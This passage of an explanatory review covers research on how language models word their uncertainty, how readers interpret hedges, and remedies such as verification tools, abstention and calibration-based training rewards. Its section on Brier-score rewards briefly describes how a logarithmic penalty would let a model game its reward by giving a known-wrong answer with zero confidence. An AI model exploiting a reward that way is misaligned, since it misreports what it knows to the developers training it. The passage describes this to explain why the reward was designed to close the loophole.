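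No real system could place hedges that way, because that requires knowing in advance which moves are wrong. For a realistic version, Poelitz and colleagues separately asked GPT-4.1 how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its estimates were spread over many pieces. These hedges marked 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of them were on errors.

The next table shows how often people accepted each kind of move. The first figure in each cell is for the group that saw descriptions without hedges, and the second is for the group that saw hedges.

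| Kind of move | Hedges on wrong moves only | Hedges placed by the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 59% → 34% | 57% → 41% |
| Right, with a hedge (false alarm) | none | 87% → 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge (missed error) | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
| Right, without a hedge | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

The perfectly placed hedges significantly reduced acceptance of the moves they marked (p = .014), and the small drop on right moves could be chance. When the hedges followed the model's own estimate, the drop on marked errors was smaller and not significant (p = .22). Acceptance changed most on the false alarms, falling from 87% to 49%, but this drop is based on 13 moves and Poelitz and colleagues didn't test it separately.

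People accepted 62% of the unmarked errors instead of 56%, as might happen if they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance. OpenAI raised that worry about GPT-4 in 2023. But six points is a small difference between groups of 42, and with perfect hedges people accepted fewer of the unmarked errors. Those hedges may have made people warier of the system in general, as first-person hedges seem to have done in Kim's experiment.

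The 69% figure is only slightly better than chance, because about 64% of all the moves were wrong and hedges placed at random would have marked real errors about that often. One of these hedges multiplied the odds of an error by only about 1.3. On the moves in this study, GPT-4.1's estimates separated right placements from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). The experiment therefore compares perfect hedges with nearly random ones and doesn't test anything in between, such as a system as good as the one in the Bayes example. This means it can't show how good a hedge has to be before it helps.

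Suppose the right decision is to accept every right move and no wrong one. By a rough calculation from the first table, people made the right decision 56% of the time with descriptions alone, 67% with perfect hedges and 54% with the model's own. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, the model's own hedges would do far more damage, lowering the figure from 75% to 59%. (This may overstate the cost. Not accepting a move includes asking the model to explain it, and a needless question is a small price.)

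People who saw only the original message accepted nearly four in five wrong moves, yet they rated the interaction the smoothest, at 4.08 out of 5. The group with perfect hedges rated it 3.29, and the group that could see the board rated it 3.00. If the raters who produce preference data respond similarly, they will give lower ratings to answers with the hedges that help users.

### How closely models' wording follows their accuracy

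The hedges of the models people use are much closer to the nearly random ones than to the perfect ones. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions without telling them to express doubt. The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, for an AUROC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%.

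A hedge from these models multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.2. That is useful, but three quarters of the errors had no hedge. The best of the five models, Gemma 4 31B, gave 61% of its wrong answers without one, and the worst, Nemotron 3 Super, gave 83%. If a model that was wrong only 20% of the time hedged its right and wrong answers at the same rates as these models, its hedged answers would be wrong 36% of the time and its unhedged ones 17%.

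Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a crucial detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. About a third of the time, the models asked what the user meant. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of the guesses were wrong. They hedged on 27% of these wrong guesses and 22% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 guesses mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

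These figures may be a little harsh. The instructions were to answer concisely, which discourages hedging, and the raters put "likely" in a middle category that didn't count as a hedge.

Models can often match their wording to their accuracy more closely when told to hedge if uncertain. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small program on people's ratings to score how confident an answer's wording sounds. They compared these scores with accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, with and without the instruction to hedge. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between expressed confidence and accuracy.

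| Model | AUROC, default → told to hedge | Calibration error in points, default → told to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 54 → 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 → 0.81 | 48 → 34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 → 0.70 | 30 → 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 → 0.57 | 58 → 43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 → 0.56 | 66 → 63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 47 → 47 |

By default, the wording of four of these six models was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A one-sentence instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4 above the level of the Bayes example, so its usual wording evidently left out information it had about its own reliability. The AUROC figures count "I don't know" as zero confidence, so some of the gain may come from declining to answer rather than from better hedges. The instruction had little effect on GPT-5, though Tao and colleagues found that its wording matched its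 accuracy better when it reasoned longer before answering.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones have improved at one part of the task, finding the right word for a known probability. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of simulated risk estimates and asked them to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for choosing stronger words for higher probabilities, and its choices were close to published expert scales. The next best, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78.

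The models did much worse when they had to describe how firm an estimate was. An estimate of 70% can rest on plenty of evidence or very little, and phrases such as "highly uncertain" are meant to convey the difference. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 on this, though its score rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured firmness by how widely the estimates varied, so the figure depends on the definition. Every model repeatedly used a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". An answer-level hedge has to convey something similar. For example, "I'm not sure whether three days in a row is short enough" is about the limits of the model's knowledge as well as the danger of ibuprofen.

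In ordinary answers, a model also has to estimate its own chance of being right. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use each uncertainty phrase consistently, for the same level of confidence each time. A model that always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% confident would mislead new users, but they could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the statement.

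Within one kind of task, the confidence behind each phrase was fairly stable. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a phrase on one set of questions predicted the confidence behind that phrase on similar questions to within 11 points. On a different kind of task, the error grew to 26 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 8 and 12 points, partly because its confidence varied little from phrase to phrase, so the phrases did little to distinguish higher confidence from lower.

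Most models' phrases ranked in a similar order from task to task, largely because the models were more confident when they didn't hedge at all. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged statements, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader of these models would therefore learn more from whether an answer is hedged than from which hedge it uses.

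But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In puzzle experiments by Poelitz and colleagues, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all made more mistakes and reported more uncertainty when the instructions were vaguer. When the researchers kept the instruction the same and added pieces that looked like the right one, mistakes rose just as sharply but reported uncertainty hardly changed. The models often became about as confident in a look-alike as they had been in the right piece. Telling a model to hedge would not help much with errors like these, because its own uncertainty estimate doesn't reflect them.

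The models also rarely mentioned the uncertainty they did report. When they saw the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. GPT-5 asked twice as often on turns where GPT-4.1 had gone wrong (22%) as on turns where GPT-4.1 had been right (11%), which is close to the ratio for hedges in *Wrong with Confidence*. But the difference almost disappeared when GPT-5 read descriptions of the pieces instead of seeing them.

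### What readers take the words to mean

Even a well-placed hedge has to convey to readers roughly how uncertain the model is. People in the puzzle study noticed the hedges. They rated the model's apparent confidence at about 36 out of 100 when its errors were hedged, compared with 87 when the same moves had no hedges. But people can notice that a model sounds unsure more easily than they can judge how unsure it is.

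In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had native speakers of seven languages read answers with various expressions of confidence. Each person gave a lower and an upper limit for how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was right. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. So even a single reader understands these expressions as a range, such as 40% to 60%, and different readers sometimes gave ranges that didn't overlap.

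Studies that assign each phrase a single value can hide this disagreement. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings to build and test their program, but kept only the 12,762 that were close to the average given by their most careful raters. Many of the discarded ratings were surely careless, but some must have come from people who really do read "I believe" differently. The scores in the table above therefore describe how a typical reader would interpret the words, and many readers would interpret them differently.

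Models and people also interpret some words differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models what probability 11 phrases express. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people but gave them higher probabilities, with the largest gap for "possible". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, likewise found that models attach less doubt to "possible" than people do. If a model uses the word the same way in its answers, someone who reads that kidney damage is "possible" will assume a lower probability than the model estimated.

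Despite the mismatch, hedges can still help people tell which answers are right. Duan and colleagues took the average values people gave to 115 phrases and used them to interpret the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, which they had prompted to express uncertainty. These values predicted which answers were right better than chance in seven of eight tests, and worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school maths problems.

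The meanings of such phrases also vary across languages, as does how people act on them. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. As in *Relying on the Unreliable*, each person decided from a reply's opening words whether to rely on it. They did this for 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language.

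When prompted to say how sure it was, GPT-4o used a weak expression such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers but only about 4% of its English ones. However, people relied more on replies that expressed confidence or doubt in Japanese than in English, even when the replies were hedged. Rathi and colleagues regard this as a danger because it cancels out the benefit of the extra hedges.

However, Japanese readers may be roughly right to discount "I think" as politeness, because GPT-4o uses it so often. The model got about 23% of the Japanese questions wrong. Even if it had hedged every wrong answer, at most 39% of its hedged answers (23 out of 59) would have been wrong. In fact, its hedges were only loosely related to its accuracy.

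That defence doesn't cover the strongest expressions. People relied on these 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of its strongly worded answers in Japanese and 11% in English. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that someone relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong, about 12% in Japanese and 7% in English.

Terranova and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, because their Japanese readers thought confident phrases sounded less confident than readers of most other languages did. The two findings are compatible if people can hear less certainty in a phrase and still act on it. But the study had only seven to ten readers per language, and a model wrote separate phrases for each language, so the Japanese phrases may themselves have been milder.

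With enough practice, readers can learn how well a system's stated confidence predicts whether its answer is right. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw an AI's answers, each with a percentage for its confidence, and judged whether each answer was right. The confidence figures were accurate for some people and systematically too high, too low or reversed for others. After each of the 50 judgments, people found out whether the AI had been right.

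| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (surer when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for an overconfident system as well as they used an accurate one. Only the reversed signal gave many of them trouble, and 44% of the group that saw it never really learned to use it.

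Chatbot users have a harder task than the people in the experiment, who saw numbers that separated right answers from wrong ones far better than any model's wording does and got feedback within seconds. Someone who takes ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice and feels fine hasn't learned whether the advice was sound. The numbers also kept the same meaning throughout the experiment, whereas the meaning of GPT-5's phrases changed with the kind of task. What a person learns about its "probably" from trivia questions could therefore mislead them about medicines.

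## What makes expressed uncertainty change a decision

Someone who correctly reads "I'm not sure" as a one-in-three chance of error still has to act on that doubt, and people often don't. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three recommendations each from an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Two of the three broke a requirement in the brief shown beside them. One lock, for example, would take two weeks to arrive, although the brief required installation within one week. At the end, the researchers explained each error and asked whether people had noticed it.

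| What people said about the error | How often they had accepted the faulty paragraph |
|---|---|
| Noticed it | 24% |
| Suspected that something was wrong | 90% |
| Noticed nothing | 92% |

A vague suspicion made almost no difference. People reported their suspicions only after learning what the error was, so some may have claimed a doubt they never had. But if the figures are roughly right, a caveat that only makes people suspicious will rarely change what they do. A remedy has to help them find the particular error or keep the bad advice from them.

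### Telling people where a system fails

Telling people which kinds of case a system gets wrong can direct their doubt. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people, who sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, satellite photographs by landscape, or birds by species. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and others saw the same answers plus notes on the types of item the AI was bad at, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The AI was a mock-up, set to be right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items and 3 of the 10 that carried notes.

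On the reviews and the birds, people with the notes were significantly more accurate than people working alone. They weren't on the satellite photographs, where people working alone already got about 90% right. This comparison combines the benefit of the notes with the benefit of having an AI at all. Compared with people who saw the AI's answers without the notes, people with the notes weren't significantly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but Blanchard and colleagues overstate the result when they say the notes improved reliance across all three domains.

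Bird identification is the clearest case of a note working. People could tell red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers fairly well by themselves, did significantly worse when they saw the AI's mistaken answers, and recovered when a note warned them. They already had the skill and only needed a reason to rely on their own judgment.

On the fake reviews, the notes made no detectable difference to accuracy on the items that carried them. People working alone got only 56% of all the reviews right, so someone who doubted the AI had little else to go on. They could still have reversed the AI's answer, because if an AI is right 20% of the time on a two-way choice, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Participants evidently didn't do this much, which suggests that a note should include advice on what to do as well as the system's failure rate.

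Part of the gain came from items without a note, where people seemed to rely on the AI more. This extra reliance was justified because the AI was right on 95% of those items, unlike the false security that OpenAI feared GPT-4's hedges would create. The benefit depends on the notes covering nearly all the kinds of items the AI tends to get wrong.

The equivalent for a chatbot would be a note that appears only on, say, questions about drug interactions and gives the model's error rate on those questions. The company would have to remeasure that rate for every new model.

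### Making an answer easier to check

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) followed Kim's 2024 experiment on hedges by testing features that might help people catch an error themselves. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

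The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures, assuming that people would treat a more accurate system the same way.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Users' accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Users' accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
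| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

(People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Chatbots almost always explain their answers, though, so the realistic benefit of links is the smaller drop in acceptance of wrong answers when an explanation is present, from 82.8% to 76.9%. Links alone work better than links with explanations when the AI is right half the time, but the combination works better when it is right 90% of the time, because explanations lead people to accept more of its good advice.

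Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened one got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to open links. More surprisingly, people who opened a link still answered incorrectly 63% of the time, even though the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

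People can notice an error without checking another source when it is visible in the answer itself. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People still accepted wrong answers with contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent ones. The two groups contained different questions, so something else about those three may have lowered acceptance. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions.

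### A button that checks the answer

A verification tool can do some of the checking for users. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people put a question to what they believed was a new health assistant. It replied with misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some people saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had to press a button to check the evidence before continuing, could press one if they wished, or had no such tool.

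The icon alone didn't make people more sceptical, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a report from Penn State, where Sundar works. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those given the choice pressed it.

That is a higher rate than in the experiment with Theta, where people opened a link on about 26% of the answers that had them. But Liao and Sundar's participants had only one answer to check, and they thought they were helping to test a product, which gave them a reason to try its buttons. Those who chose to press one may also have been more doubtful already. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the tool would reduce trust in true answers. And because the outcome was a credibility rating, it can't show whether anyone would have acted differently.

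Tools and links can also make checking seem unnecessary. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) varied several features of AI search results at once to separate their effects. Cues to verify didn't make people more likely to verify, and credible sources made them less likely to. Theta's links raised people's confidence in their final answers even when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although most people hadn't opened them.

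### Questions that reassure

When a model doesn't know what someone needs, asking is usually better than guessing, but it can make people less wary. Before each recommendation in the smart-lock experiment, half of the participants answered two questions, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. The other half went straight to the recommendation.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
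|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Some of the rise in the first row was justified, because the recommendations now fitted people's preferences. The rise in the second row was not, because the assistant followed the answers people gave but still broke a requirement in the brief.

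People missed errors more often in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of recommendations with an error there and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. Someone who has just discussed installation with the assistant may assume that it has dealt with all of it, including the deadline. Zheng and colleagues found that the questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied but did not change their general trust in the assistant.

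The same could happen with the sore back. A chatbot that asks how many days the person plans to take ibuprofen before answering will seem to have considered the case carefully. It may have, but asking the question doesn't show that its answer is correct.

### Withholding the advice

When an AI abstains, users don't need to doubt or check its advice, because there is none to follow. But abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (October 2026). Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions, choosing an option, seeing the AI's advice and then choosing again. One group got advice every time. The other group was told beforehand that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, and twice saw only "No advice available". The researchers measured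 how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups got advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two kinds of people was significant, but the fall in the bottom row could be chance. People's responses to abstention varied with how expert they thought they were, but their initial accuracy didn't predict those responses.

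Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts interested in the AI's advice. On decisions where their first choice was wrong, their acceptance of the advice fell from 57% to 41% when the AI advised every time, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes abstained. These figures come from only 182 decisions. Clinicians' acceptance of software alerts declines similarly when too many arrive at once.

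Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort. The self-rated experts reported a lower burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.14 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), but by the paper's own estimate this accounted for only 2.3 points of the 15-percentage-point difference in their acceptance. The AI that always advised may also have irritated people by correcting them needlessly. On the two decisions where the other AI abstained, it recommended switching to another option, even to people whose own choice was just as good. The researchers found no sign that people who met more of these disagreements accepted less advice later, but the study still compares silence with somewhat pointless advice.

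The AI abstained at random, and all of its advice was good. The experiment therefore shows how people react when a system sometimes gives no advice, but not how they benefit when it abstains on questions it would get wrong. It also can't show whether self-rated experts would accept more bad advice too, which would be natural if they thought the system gave advice only when it was useful.

### Training a model on its reader's forecasts

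All of these remedies either add something to the model's answer or remove it. Developers can also train the model so that its own expressions of doubt are informative. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts from it. Suppose a doctor reads a model's notes on many patients and concludes each time that condition A is 60% likely. If the model is linguistically calibrated for that doctor, about 60% of those patients have condition A.

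The training has two stages. In the first, the model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model merges them into one whose wording reflects how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the drafts name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the merged paragraph should present Alt-J as very likely and Blur as possible but unlikely. In the second, the researchers train the original model to write paragraphs like the merged ones.

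The second stage is reinforcement learning:

1. The researchers take a trivia question with a known answer and ask the model for a paragraph on the topic.
2. A reader sees the paragraph and the question, and divides 100% of probability among the possible answers.
3. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

In symbols, if the reader's forecast after reading paragraph *z* gives the right answer *y* to question *x* a probability of $f(x,z)_y$, the reward is

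$$R = \ln f(x,z)_y$$

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the one the model rates more likely is right 60% of the time. If the model's paragraph leads the reader to forecast 60% and 40%, the average reward is 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.67. If a more confident paragraph leads the reader to forecast 90% and 10%, the average is 0.6 ln 0.9 + 0.4 ln 0.1, or about −0.98. The confident paragraph scores slightly better when the model is right and far worse when it is wrong. Because the reward depends on the reader's forecast, a routine caveat that barely changes the forecast adds little reward.

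Hiring people to read every paragraph would be too slow, so software does the reading during training. One small model lists the answers a paragraph mentions, and another gives each a probability.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, in this way. People who read its answers made forecasts that were much better calibrated, and at least as accurate, as those made by people who read answers from a version trained only to be factually accurate. Its answers also expressed a wide range of confidence. Without that range, a model that is right 60% of the time could be perfectly calibrated by expressing 60% confidence in everything, and readers couldn't use its confidence to choose what to check.

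Band and colleagues confirmed the result with human readers only on trivia questions. For science questions, biomedical questions and biographies, they relied on simulated readers. They also told the human readers to ignore anything they already knew. The test therefore shows that people can extract a probability from a sentence such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", which isn't very hard, but not what they do with that probability when they have their own opinion or when circumstances limit their options.

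### Rewarding an honest number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, leave the reader out. Their model gives an answer and a number for its confidence, and a program checks the answer. The reward is one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, minus a penalty called the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

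Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

Raising the stated confidence from 60% to 90% gains 0.15 points when the answer is right and loses 0.45 when it is wrong. At a 60% chance of being right, the loss outweighs the gain. Understating confidence by the same amount costs just as much. In general, if the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as

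$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance, so a model scores highest when it states its confidence honestly. The first term grows with *p*, so an honest model can still raise its score by finding better answers.

The choice of penalty matters. Suppose the developers subtracted a logarithmic penalty instead, ln *q* for right answers and ln(1 − *q*) for wrong ones, each with its sign reversed. An honest model with a 60% chance of being right would then average 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07. It could do better by giving an answer that it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which scores exactly zero. The Brier penalty can never exceed one point, which closes this loophole. (Band and colleagues can use a logarithm safely because their reward depends on the probability of the right answer, and nonsense doesn't raise that.)

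Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared it with a version trained only on whether its answers were right.

| | Right-or-wrong reward | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
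| Calibration error, same kind of question | 37 points | 3 points |
| AUROC, same kind of question | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, six other sets of questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other sets | 46 points | 21 points |
| AUROC, six other sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier penalty made it informative with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, reducing the calibration error from 37 points to 34. On unfamiliar questions, though, the trained model's confidence was still off by a large margin, 21 points on average, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in two answers that couldn't both be right.

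*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 guide to building AI systems, describes the method as a drop-in replacement for right-or-wrong rewards. That is mathematically correct, but the replacement works only where a program can check the answer. There is no answer key for whether three days of ibuprofen is safe for a particular patient. Where a learned reward model has to do the scoring, its tendency to score expressed doubt lower could work against the method.

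No human or simulated user read the confidence figures in this experiment. That is a gap, because a model's performance on its own is a poor guide to how well people do with it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical study in which lay people using leading models identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. They also cite more encouraging work, in which explanations that matched the model's internal confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's accuracy. An obvious next experiment would compare the decisions people make using a model trained with the Brier penalty to those people make using the ordinary version.

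### What the remedies cost

In the experiment with Theta, people spent 2.11 minutes on answers where they opened a link and 1.08 minutes on the others. At that rate, checking 20 answers a day would take about 20 extra minutes. Training a model to express uncertainty can also make its output longer. With the Brier penalty, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 249 tokens per question instead of 92, because it reasoned about its uncertainty first. Skipping that reasoning reduced the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error from 3 points to 9.

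Some remedies also lose good advice. Adding links to Theta's answers didn't make users accept fewer correct ones, but replacing an explanation with links did, lowering acceptance from 78.2% to 73.4%. Abstention withholds the whole answer, and Band and colleagues object that users then don't even learn which possibilities are plausible. A chatbot that declined the ibuprofen question because it was unsure about three days would also leave out the correct and useful warning about blood pressure.

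These designs affected satisfaction differently. Cabrera's notes didn't detectably change how helpful or trustworthy people found the AI. But people rated Theta's answers as less well justified when they had links and no explanation (4.45 out of 7 for right answers, against 5.99 with both), and they gave lower ratings to answers whose links they had opened. The clarifying questions made people more satisfied, even though they read less carefully and accepted more errors. A company that chose between these designs by user ratings would probably keep the questions and explanations, and might well drop the links, which got people to check.
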